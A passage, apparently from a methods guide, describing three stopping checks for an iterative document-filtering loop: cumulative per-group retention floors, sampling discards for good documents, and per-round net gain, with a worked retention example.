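1. **Retention in each group.** In the frozen reference sample, calculate what share of each group's wanted documents the loop has kept since the start. If any group is below its floor, undo the round and repair the filter.
2. **Good documents among the discards.** Read a fresh random sample of all discards and one from each group. If too many are good, restore documents or improve the seed set, even if the rounds have stopped changing anything.
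3. **Gain from the round.** Count the unwanted documents removed or the new good ones found, and set these against the good ones lost. If there is no clear gain in two successive rounds, and the other two checks pass, stop.

The floor should apply to the share of harmless documents kept over all rounds so far, not to each round separately. In the earlier retention table, a small group kept 94% of its harmless documents after one round and 86% after two. With a cumulative floor of 90%, the developer would accept the first round and undo the second. With a floor of 85% for each round, all five rounds would pass, and the group would lose a total of 41% of its harmless documents.

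If the floor is 90%, a result of 86% is clearly too low in a reference sample of 500, but in a sample of 50 the shortfall could easily be chance. For kinds of document too rare to have their own sample, the developer can set a similar floor on how many of those kinds remain.

Nobody appears to have tested these three checks together, and the right limits depend on the filter's purpose. For example, someone removing weapons instructions might accept losing more chemistry pages than someone removing spam.
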